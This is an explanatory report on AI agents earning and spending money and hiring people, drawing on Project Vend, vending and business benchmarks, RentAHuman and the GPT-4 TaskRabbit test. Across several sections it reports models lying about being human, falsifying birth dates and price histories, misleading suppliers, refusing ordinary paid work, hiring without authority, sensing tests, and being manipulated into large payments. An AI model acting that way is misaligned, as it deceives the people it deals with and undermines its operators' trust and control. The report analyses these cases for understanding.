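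The protocol could carry a $20 payment as easily as a 1-cent one, but it suits data better than errands because the seller has to run a server that quotes a price and delivers as soon as the money arrives. A photographer doesn't normally have such a server, and if a marketplace ran one for her, the agent would have to pay before she took any photos.

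## Can an agent earn money and keep it?

An agent that pays people can get the money as an allowance from its operator or as donations from strangers, or it can earn the money by running a business, doing paid work or trading. It could also steal money by breaking into accounts or wallets.

### Allowances and donations

An allowance is the easiest source of money for an agent because getting it takes no skill. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run real and simulated businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna uses Anthropic's Claude model and manages a shop in the city with human employees. The lease costs $7,500 a month, so if the rent came out of the allowance, rent alone would use it up in just over 13 months.

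The founders opened the shop to find out what an agent can and can't handle, so they may keep it going at a loss. An agent can therefore have a budget as long as its operator finds the results useful, even if it earns nothing.

To get donations, an agent has to interest or persuade people. Truth Terminal's jokes brought it bitcoin and memecoins, but few accounts get that much attention. The evidence on persuasion is better. Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Participants gave real money, which is much stronger evidence than a survey answer about whether they would.

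But the study compares how well AI systems and people persuade someone who is already in the conversation. An agent working alone would also have to find people willing to talk to it. Canvassers usually collect for charities, and people may give less if the agent keeps the money. Still, each extra conversation costs the agent very little, so fundraising could be profitable even if most people refuse.

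### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could email Andon Labs to ask employees to come to the office and restock the shop. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

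The first phase lost money. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic employees also talked Claudius into discounts. It offered them 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. If an item costs $3 and sells for $4, that discount removes the whole profit. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

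The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item and collect money before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was one of the most effective changes.

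Adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive helped less. It cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour Cash.

Better models and tools probably explain much of the improvement, but Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. An AI-run kiosk for reporters at the Wall Street Journal, which started with $1,000, did much worse. Futurism reports that the AI ruined itself financially by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An agent that profits from friendly customers may not profit from people trying to get things free.

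The profitable weeks also depended on people, who delivered goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. Claudius could not make purchases itself and had to check with a person first, so it was at the second level of financial autonomy. An independent business would have to pay for this help, the model and the premises.

Some of Andon Labs' agents did have to pay for physical work. By August 2025 the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). If an agent asked for help with restocking, Andon Labs could provide it for a fee, using someone the company had arranged in advance. Sales averaged about $2,000 per machine, and the agent had to pay for stock and help out of that.

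Claudius once offered a job as its security officer to an employee who had reported thefts from the fridge. The pay was $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The shop's revenue could have paid for a few hours' work, so in this case the obstacle was a lack of permission.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the machine had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Andon Labs opens such businesses as experiments, so this growth isn't evidence of profit.

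### Profits in a simulation

Models earn much more in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run ends early if the model fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten consecutive days.

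Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances from September. The last column compares them with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could reach in a year, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*:

| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
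| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

GPT-6 Astra made a profit of $15,015 after subtracting the initial $500. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) during a run, which would cost $1,200 to $2,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million. That would leave about $13,000 to $13,800, before any charge for the text the model reads. But the profit is simulated, and whoever runs the test pays the model bill in real dollars.

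Some of the models' tactics would be risky in a real business. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that it had received duplicate shipments. A real supplier could stop delivering or sue, so a simulation that doesn't fully model these reactions may overstate what an agent could earn.

A test can also understate what a model could earn. In November 2026 the newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a complaint was an exam question. It also bargained weakly and missed out on wholesale prices by placing only small orders. Its low rank may be due as much to its suspicion as to a lack of business skill.

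Selling snacks is also fairly simple compared with running a company. In CEO-Bench, a test built by researchers at Princeton University, an agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients. It pays most costs immediately but may wait weeks for the benefits, and it can't directly see how satisfied its customers are. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke and that a simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly every model.

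### Fifteen real businesses

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the best recent test with real money, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses and tried to make as much profit as they could. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a browser, email and web hosting. The agents had to come up with business ideas without human help. They couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and couldn't sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

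All 15 businesses lost money over the 77 hours. The table adds up Andon Labs' figures for each model's five businesses. Spending is revenue plus the net loss:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Net loss | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | 0 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | 41 cents |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | 9 cents |
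| Total | 12 | $826 | $3,568 | $2,742 | 23 cents |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, so the true result was worse.

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' judgment that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. A business that never sells anything can't pay anyone for long, even if its losses are small.

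Claude Fable 5.2 came second but did far better as a seller. It made $316 from energy reports that builders need for permits and $338 from printed programmes for funerals. All its customers came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked its ads bought something. A typical rate for a business run by people is about 4%, according to Faisal. At that rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, slightly less than the $1,711 Fable spent. More orders would have cost more to fulfil, so better web pages alone would probably have brought Fable close to breaking even but not into profit.

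The test was short, and new businesses often lose money in their first week because they pay for advertising before customers return or recommend them. With only five businesses per model, a couple of large orders could have changed the results a lot. The results are good evidence that these agents couldn't quickly make a new business profitable, but weaker evidence about what they would earn in a year.

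Together the agents spent less than a quarter of their $15,000, even counting any sales revenue they may have spent, so a lack of money did not stop them. Identity and legal authority caused more trouble. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. This let Gemini complete tasks that the other models passed to a person, but a bank or payment company could close the account if it discovered the false date.

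### Freelance work and trading

Freelance work costs less to start than a shop, because the client brings the job and pays for it. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. No client hires or pays the agents, so the index measures potential income. To earn the money, an agent would also have to win the job and pass any identity check on the freelance platform.

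Whether freelance work pays depends on how often the agent succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *p*, earns a fee *F* for each success and spends *c* on every attempt, its average profit per attempt is:

*p* × *F* − *c*

Suppose an agent attempts $200 projects at a cost of $15 each and succeeds at one in ten. It makes an average profit of $5 per attempt, but nine out of ten clients receive bad work, and their reviews would soon make it hard to find new clients. An agent therefore needs a much higher success rate than this formula implies, or a way to recognise its bad work before sending it.

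Competition between agents could also push fees down. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelance market in which language models bid for jobs or skipped a round to improve their skills. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won the most work by bidding low, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. When the researchers revealed each round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and prices kept falling. The agents also spent less time improving their skills.

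The jobs were simulated and most of the models were from 2025, so the amounts don't show what agents can earn from real clients. The mechanism still seems plausible, because an operator can run many copies of an agent at once and software has no rent to pay. If many agents can do the same job, the fee may fall towards the cost of running the model. Chiu and colleagues found that a wider range of job types spread the work more evenly among agents, because each could build a reputation in a different speciality.

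Trading requires no clients or deliveries, so an agent with a funded account can start immediately. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six AI models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts whose value follows the price of a coin. Two models made a profit and four lost money. The models are now old, and the result was weak evidence of trading skill even at the time, because if each model had a 50% chance of making a profit, at least two of the six would do so 89% of the time.

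A trading agent must also earn enough to cover its model costs. If it consults a model every two minutes at 2 cents a time, it spends $14.40 a day, or about $5,260 a year. With a $10,000 account, it would need a return of 53% a year to pay for the model, before trading fees. With $1 million, it would need only 0.5%. Trading therefore suits an agent that already has a lot of money much better than one trying to earn its first few hundred dollars.

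### How agents lose money

A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. That is roughly 1,400 times the request, so the agent more likely got the quantity wrong than decided to be generous. The $450,000 is probably a paper value, like the figures for Truth Terminal's wallet, so the real loss may have been smaller.

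In another case, about $150,000 left a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, after someone sent a manipulated request. Anthropic's employees had obtained discounts and free snacks from Claudius just by asking and arguing. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems arose because its training to be helpful led it to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. People have a strong reason to look for such weaknesses in an agent that deals with the public and controls a large balance.

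Spending limits can reduce such losses. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had enforced a $500 limit per payment and valued the tokens correctly, the agent could have sent the $320 but not the $450,000. A limit per payment isn't enough by itself, since 100 strangers could each ask for $320 and receive $32,000 in total. A daily limit would stop most of those payments, but it would also prevent the agent from making a large legitimate payment without asking for approval.

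Insurance might return some of the money afterwards. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose that the company providing an agent promise that it will follow certain rules, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list, and put money in escrow under a smart contract. The software records the agent's actions, and a user who thinks the agent broke a rule can file a claim. An independent verifier checks the record, and if the claim is correct, the contract pays the user a fixed amount.

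In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed the agents' software to record approvals and other security details in a structured form. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without violations.

The system would be most useful for clear mistakes, such as a payment above an agreed cap. It would help less when someone persuades an agent to make a bad purchase within its limits, because the agent wouldn't have broken a rule that a program can check. The provider also sets the payout in advance, so a user who loses $450,000 might get back only $1,000.

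## What happens when agents can hire people through a marketplace?

An agent with a company card can order work from a courier firm, but it can't easily pay a stranger to photograph a shopfront. RentAHuman, the marketplace Mehta and Deshkumar studied, takes payment from an agent or a person and passes it to whoever does the job. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it on 1 February 2026. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that it took a day and a half to make, with AI writing the code.

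Programs could hire people long before RentAHuman, but mostly for small online tasks such as labelling pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk offered that kind of work from 2005 until it closed on 30 September 2026, according to the Argentine news site iProfesional. RentAHuman is new in that it invites agents to request physical work.

### One job from posting to payment

Suppose an agent wants a photograph of a shopfront in Nairobi and offers $25. Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, which reproduces RentAHuman's instructions for agents, and RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, its home page, describe a process along these lines:

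1. The agent connects through MCP or the API and registers with a name and an email address. It immediately gets an access key, with no person involved. It can instead generate a code that its operator enters on the website to link the two. People can also post jobs through ordinary web pages.
2. The agent posts a listing, which the site calls a bounty, with the task, the place, the price and the proof it wants. One listing can offer up to 500 places.
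3. People apply, and the agent accepts one of them. It can also search the profiles by skill and hourly rate and write to somebody directly.
4. The agent or its operator pays the money into escrow, where it stays until the job is done.
5. The worker takes the photograph and uploads it.
6. The agent checks the photograph against the task and approves it, which releases the money to the worker.

Escrow protects the worker from an agent that stops responding. In the instructions' example of a job for one chosen person, the worker gets the money two days after the deadline if the agent does nothing. An agent that rejects the work can open a dispute, which freezes the money until a human administrator decides.

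Software can settle the easy cases, but only from the evidence the worker sends, so an old photograph of the right shop might pass. Becher reports that workers typically upload photographs with a verified time or location stamp. The stamps make cheating harder, but the photographs can't prove much about the quality of a job like cleaning a room.

A person is most likely to step in at the payment step. On a standard account, the agent receives a link to a Stripe payment page, and for some bookings the instructions specify that the operator pays. This is the second level of financial autonomy. An agent with its own virtual card could presumably make the payment itself, up to the card's limit, which would be the third level.

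Enterprise accounts skip the payment in step 4 and pay after confirming that the work is complete. An agent working for such a customer can hire someone without holding any money at the time, but it needs an operator whose credit RentAHuman accepts.

### From stablecoins to Stripe

At launch, workers received stablecoins after finishing a job, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Other payment methods soon followed. Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents*, also from February, describes escrow payments with cryptocurrency as an alternative. In March, Becher listed cryptocurrency, Stripe and platform credits.

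By September, workers were withdrawing their earnings through Stripe Connect, which marketplaces use to pay sellers and freelancers. The French technology site Clubic reports that RentAHuman was adding an 18% fee to the client's bill for escrow payments at that time. The $25 photograph would cost the agent's operator $29.50, and the worker would receive $25 before her expenses and tax.

Most people who posted jobs seem to have thought about prices in ordinary currency rather than cryptocurrency. Of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February, 290 gave the price in dollars or euros, and 13 used ether, USDC or bitcoin. These are listed prices, so they don't show how anybody was paid.

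Cryptocurrency was probably a convenient way to start, because two founders could pay people in many countries without first setting up a payment processor. But it does little to lower the cost of hiring. On a $25 job, the 18% fee is $4.50. A card processor would take about $1 and a USDC transfer on Base costs less than a cent, so paying in USDC could save the operator only about a dollar. RentHuman, a smaller marketplace in Russia, accepts only the stablecoin USDT and charges 20%, according to its entry in Glama, a directory of MCP servers. Its reason for not using cards may be that Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia in 2022.

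An agent can therefore hire a stranger without cryptocurrency if a marketplace stands between them. But paying by card and through Stripe brings back identity checks, including some that Stripe Connect runs on the worker. Cryptocurrency still matters to workers Stripe doesn't serve and to operators who want to stay anonymous. API Evangelist's July profile of the site's API, *Rentahuman*, lists USDC as a second way to fund escrow, so agents may still be able to pay in cryptocurrency even after the change to Stripe withdrawals.

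### What the first listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar copied every listing that RentAHuman showed publicly on 20 February 2026. The site's records reveal how each poster had connected:

| Channel | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 67.3% |
| API | 52 | 17.2% |
| MCP | 47 | 15.5% |

The API and MCP listings together make up 32.7% of the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as the minimum share of automated posting, since a program can also operate the website through a browser. The share posted by AI agents could be lower, because someone can post through the API with a short script that contains no AI, or use MCP to dictate a listing to a chatbot.

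There is better evidence that software posted some of the listings than that an AI model decided to post them. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. A few listings gave workers an address for sending results that always points to the sender's own computer, so a program probably wrote those listings and nobody checked them.

Other listings read as if an agent came up with them itself. An MCP account called Clawdia posted a request for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, called Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar consider the second listing consistent with autonomous authorship, but a human operator could have requested either as a joke, and they accept that they can't rule out a person behind such accounts.

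The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each, and 37.5% of the listings paid less than $10. Only 14 listings required somebody to be at a particular place. The paper gives this as 8.3% of the listings, although 14 out of 303 is 4.6%.

Several of the paper's totals disagree in this way:

| Measure | One figure | The other figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 | 29,953 |
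| Places filled, out of 12,049 | 295, which is 2.4% | 0.8% |

The lower number of applications is probably right, because it matches the total across the three channels and fits the paper's statement that 5.3% of views led to an application. Of the 295 filled places, 194 were on nine listings that had filled only some of their places. Without those 194, the fill rate would be 0.8%, so the lower figure may leave them out.

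Either way, nearly all the places were empty. People had sent at least 100 applications for each place filled, so a shortage of willing workers can't explain the low fill rate. But a few listings with hundreds of places each have a large effect on the rate. Of the 303 listings, 48 (16%) had a status showing that the poster had taken on at least one worker. Another 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those recorded no worker.

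Mehta and Deshkumar think that many posters of these 35 listings got what they wanted from applicants and never paid. To test this, one of them applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. The applicant did so and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Escrow doesn't help in such a case because the worker acts before the poster has agreed to anything. A single test can't show how common this is, and some posters may have closed their listings because they changed their minds or found help elsewhere.

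### Abusive listings and how to screen for them

Two researchers independently read all 303 listings and agreed closely about which ones raised security concerns. They sorted these into six categories:

| What the listing asked for | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Checking places, people or facts for an unknown purpose | 12 | $10 |
| Opening online accounts in bulk | 8 | $13 |
| Following or promoting social media accounts | 5 | $1 |
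| Signing up through referral links to collect bonuses | 5 | $4 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |

Some of these listings are plainly requests for help with fraud, but the largest category is more doubtful. Seven of its twelve listings came from one automated system that asked workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and report its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar include them because somebody could use the same method to prepare an attack, and a worker who sees only one small task couldn't tell that it was part of one. That concern is reasonable, but the twelve listings are evidence that the marketplace makes such harm possible, not that twelve attempts were made.

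RentAHuman didn't appear to be screening listings at the time, so Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and ran them on the same 303 listings. Five rules flagged suspicious wording, such as a request to create accounts. Another flagged any listing that moved payment or contact off the site, and the last flagged low pay combined with many openings. The rules flagged 52 listings in total, and the researchers judged 51 of them abusive and one harmless.

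Only one of the rules' 52 flags was wrong, which is impressive for rules this simple, but they would probably do worse on new listings. The researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling these listings, so they already knew what wording to look for. They also added two borderline listings to the abusive group after the rules had flagged them. The six categories add up to only 35 listings, although the rules correctly flagged 51, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

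The rule about low pay and many places flagged 35 of the 52 listings. As the site changes, it could flag legitimate listings, because a company that wants 200 people to film themselves folding laundry would also offer many places at low pay. A dishonest poster could avoid the rule by splitting one large listing into several small ones.

Even so, rules like these could help a small company decide which listings to read first. In February, one employee could have read the 52 flagged listings in an afternoon. Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend limiting how fast one account can post and requiring a person to approve risky jobs.

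### Who was hiring at the end of May

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, repeated the exercise with a larger collection from 31 May. After leaving out advertisements and people offering their own services, 779 listings remained. Two coders read each one, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 48.5% of the listings required physical action, and the site's own labels gave the type of poster:

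| Label on the poster | Listings | Share of all listings | Share requiring physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 676 | 87% | 45% |
| Agent or bot | 72 | 9% | 75% |
| Other | 31 | 4% | 71% |

Outsiders can't verify these labels, which come from the users or the platform. They were unreliable in February, when 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected had the label "human", including every one posted through the API or MCP. Some of the 676 "human" listings may therefore come from agents. People may also be mislabeled as agents, since someone who wants publicity may prefer to appear as a bot.

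Liteplo gave a similar account to the Spanish newspaper El País, saying that most listings come from humans who run or use agents (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*). He added that users identify themselves, so his statement may rest on the same labels. But he promotes the site as a place where agents hire people, so he would have had more reason to exaggerate the agents' share than to understate it.

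Listings with the agent label asked for physical work more often than those with the human label, as one would expect if agents mainly hire people for things software can't do. The evidence is weak because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of them were research fieldwork. YeckehZaare noticed the pattern after collecting the data and presents it as a hypothesis.

Four months after the launch, YeckehZaare found 54 public requests for physical work that named an agent or bot as the poster (75% of 72 listings). Agents may have arranged more jobs by writing to people directly, which a collection of public listings could miss.

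Of the 779 listings, 404 (52%) had been cancelled by the time the data was collected, so the number of listings is a poor guide to the amount of work available. Workers didn't necessarily lose money on the cancelled jobs, because the poster may have withdrawn a job before anybody did it.

The study mainly examines what workers must reveal to prove they did a job. Photographs were the most common proof after written confirmation and were requested in 37.1% of listings. Proof of identity was requested in 30.9%, and 24.4% involved the worker's own account on another service. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 for such demands, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. The scale is YeckehZaare's own and no workers have tested it, so the individual demands are more informative than the score. A poster who can't visit the site, whether an agent or a person abroad, has to rely on such evidence, and the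 advertised price doesn't show how much of it the worker must supply.

Rival marketplaces had almost no listings. YeckehZaare found one on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. The instructions for Human Pages describe 31 tools for agents, including job offers, messaging and continuous payments, with USDC as the default currency. An agent could connect to it as easily as to RentAHuman, so technical features can't explain the shortage. But few posters or workers have a reason to use an empty marketplace.

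### What workers found

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire in February at $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, but got no reply. Next, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

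Rogers took a third job but earned nothing from that either. According to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reprint of his article, he "didn't make a single cent". Becher adds that he found human founders closely directing supposedly autonomous bots to promote their companies. The $110 offer is still instructive because the agent offered money for an easy task but couldn't get this particular person to do it, and its persistence seems to have made things worse.

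Workers reported similar experiences eight months later. According to iProfesional, El País spoke to four people who offered their services on the site, and none had received a job from an AI. A software engineer had found no work and knew nobody who had been paid. A film-maker applied to make a video for about $300 and heard nothing. Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, an AI researcher, was not paid for some of the tasks he did, had to press for payment on others, and had $3 in his account.

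Some people do get paid. Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist, offered $70 for somebody to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Someone did it, although Weiler himself had posted the job. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, and Pérez Colomé doesn't report whether an agent or a person posted it.

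It is often hard to decide whether an AI hired somebody, even when all the facts are known. If a user tells an agent to find and hire a craftsman, Pérez Tempranillo considers that a human decision, because the agent only handles the arrangements. He would count it as hiring by an AI if the agent, while working on a larger task, decided by itself that paying a designer for a logo was the best option. By his standard, a listing posted through MCP and labeled "agent" might still be a person's decision.

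RentAHuman's terms make the client responsible for the agent's actions and for paying the people it hires, according to Clubic. This doesn't settle who legally employs the worker. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), which a lawyer wrote after signing up as a worker, also raises that question.

### How many people have been paid?

The number that RentAHuman advertises most prominently is its number of profiles:

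| Date in 2026 | Profiles or sign-ups | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 539,000 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| 11 March | More than 590,000 | Becher |
| July | More than 776,000 | JURIST |
| September | More than 800,000 | Clubic |
| Early December | More than 787,000 | RentAHuman |

All these figures come from the company. More than two thirds of the December total had signed up within three weeks of the launch, when the site was in the news. Growth then slowed, and the number may have fallen slightly in the autumn. Creating a profile is free, so many of these people probably signed up out of curiosity and never came back.

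Far less is known about paid jobs. Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if each had gone to a different person, fewer than 1% of the 590,000 workers would have had one. Experiences like those of Rogers and the four workers in El País are therefore unsurprising, and don't necessarily mean that they were unlucky or chose the wrong jobs. The number of paid jobs may be lower than 5,500, because some workers report completing jobs without being paid. Clubic noted in September that the profile counter doesn't show how many people have received money.

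Becher compares the 590,000 workers with 11,300 active listings, or about 50 workers per listing. The true ratio was probably much higher. On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the home page advertised 12,049 bounties, which is exactly the total number of places in the 303 listings they found. If the home page was also counting places in March, the number of separate listings was a small fraction of 11,300.

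RentAHuman's revenue doesn't show how much work was done through the site, because it took a cut of completed jobs but also sold verified profiles to workers for $9.99 a month. Liteplo claims the company reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, in his profile on *RentAHuman*, a page published by its investor Y Combinator. At an 18% fee, earning that from jobs alone would take about $111,000 of paid work a month, or more than 4,400 jobs at $25. About 2,000 subscribers, or 0.4% of the 500,000 users he mentions, would bring in the same amount without any jobs. The word "recurring" suggests subscriptions, so much of the early revenue may have come from people hoping to find work.

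According to iProfesional, YeckehZaare concludes that RentAHuman has proved that many people are willing to work for agents, but has not proved that many agents are hiring. YeckehZaare expects hiring to grow once agents can act and pay on their own. That may be right, but in 2026 agents could already register themselves, post jobs and spend within preset limits, and only a few appear to have used the site to hire anyone.

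RentAHuman has meanwhile found other customers. Its Y Combinator page describes collecting data for AI and robotics firms, such as recordings of household chores for training robots, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The company now also sells user testing and sign-holding campaigns to anyone through its home page. The ongoing data-collection programmes may become its steadiest source of work, but it reserves them for a partner and deliberately leaves them out of its tools for agents.

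## Have people acted for an AI system that did not pay them itself?

Agents on RentAHuman offer strangers money, but people have also worked for AI systems that paid them nothing or left a company to pay them. These cases test the claim that an AI system can't get people to do physical work unless it can pay them itself. The people acted for pay from the system's operator, out of curiosity or goodwill, on an employer's authority, or because the system had deceived them, often for more than one of these reasons.

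### The TaskRabbit test

The best-known case is a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. According to Boing Boing (2023), GPT-4 messaged a worker, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker sent the answer.

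*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives the full exchange and shows that people did far more of the work than the short version suggests. Hiring somebody was the researchers' idea. They told the model to find a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, the false name Mary Brown and the details of a debit card with $250 on it. The model could only write commands, so a researcher operated the web browser for it and interpreted unclear commands generously.

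The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account within about 20 minutes of saying hello. But logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model planned to delegate this to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher deleted that plan and wrote new reasoning for the model, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker for more help.

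By this time the worker had logged an hour's work and thanked "Mary" for the job, so solving two more CAPTCHAs was a favour. The worker had just asked for a good review and may have done it to get one. The worker asked whether "Mary" was a robot after the first CAPTCHA, and the model lied about its eyesight before the second. The model gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA expired before the model could enter the answer, and the researcher ended the test.

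GPT-4 could write messages that a worker found convincing. The test is weak evidence that it could have hired anyone by itself, and ARC Evals no longer helps models that get stuck in its tests. The test is also weak evidence that deception was necessary, because the worker had done most of the job before asking the question, and pay is enough to explain that part. Nobody tried an honest answer, so the worker might have solved the last CAPTCHA for a robot too. None of the work was physical.

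### Employees of a shop that an agent manages

Andon Labs opened its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, on 1 April 2026. Its agent Luna posted the job advertisements and interviewed the applicants, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*. RetailWire reports that interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes and that about half of the applicants got an offer. Fortune (2026) mentions two full-time employees. An employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that the agent had hired three people by August. He worked part-time, so the two counts probably agree.

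Luna doesn't pay these people. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their wages. If Luna cancels a shift, Andon Labs staff sort out the pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Applicants therefore only had to trust an ordinary company to pay them, which is much easier than trusting a program to do so.

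The wages also don't depend on how well the agent runs the shop, because Andon Labs covers the losses. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of that report, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. That estimate may be too low, since rent is $7,500 a month, which would leave only $250 a day for stock and wages.

Luna also found painters and other contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. These jobs fit the claim that an agent must be able to pay people in order to hire them, although the money belonged to Andon Labs. The employees are the counterexample, because they have done physical work for months under an agent that has no control over their wages.

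Applicants didn't always know that they were talking to an AI. Andon Labs, quoted by Good Morning America, says that Luna disclosed this when asked but didn't always volunteer it. Luna wrote, in an explanation quoted by RetailWire, that saying so in the advertisement would confuse candidates and put off good ones. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

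It isn't clear that telling people about the AI would have put them off. The part-time employee had worked there since the opening, knew his manager was an AI, and said the job was the easiest he had ever had.

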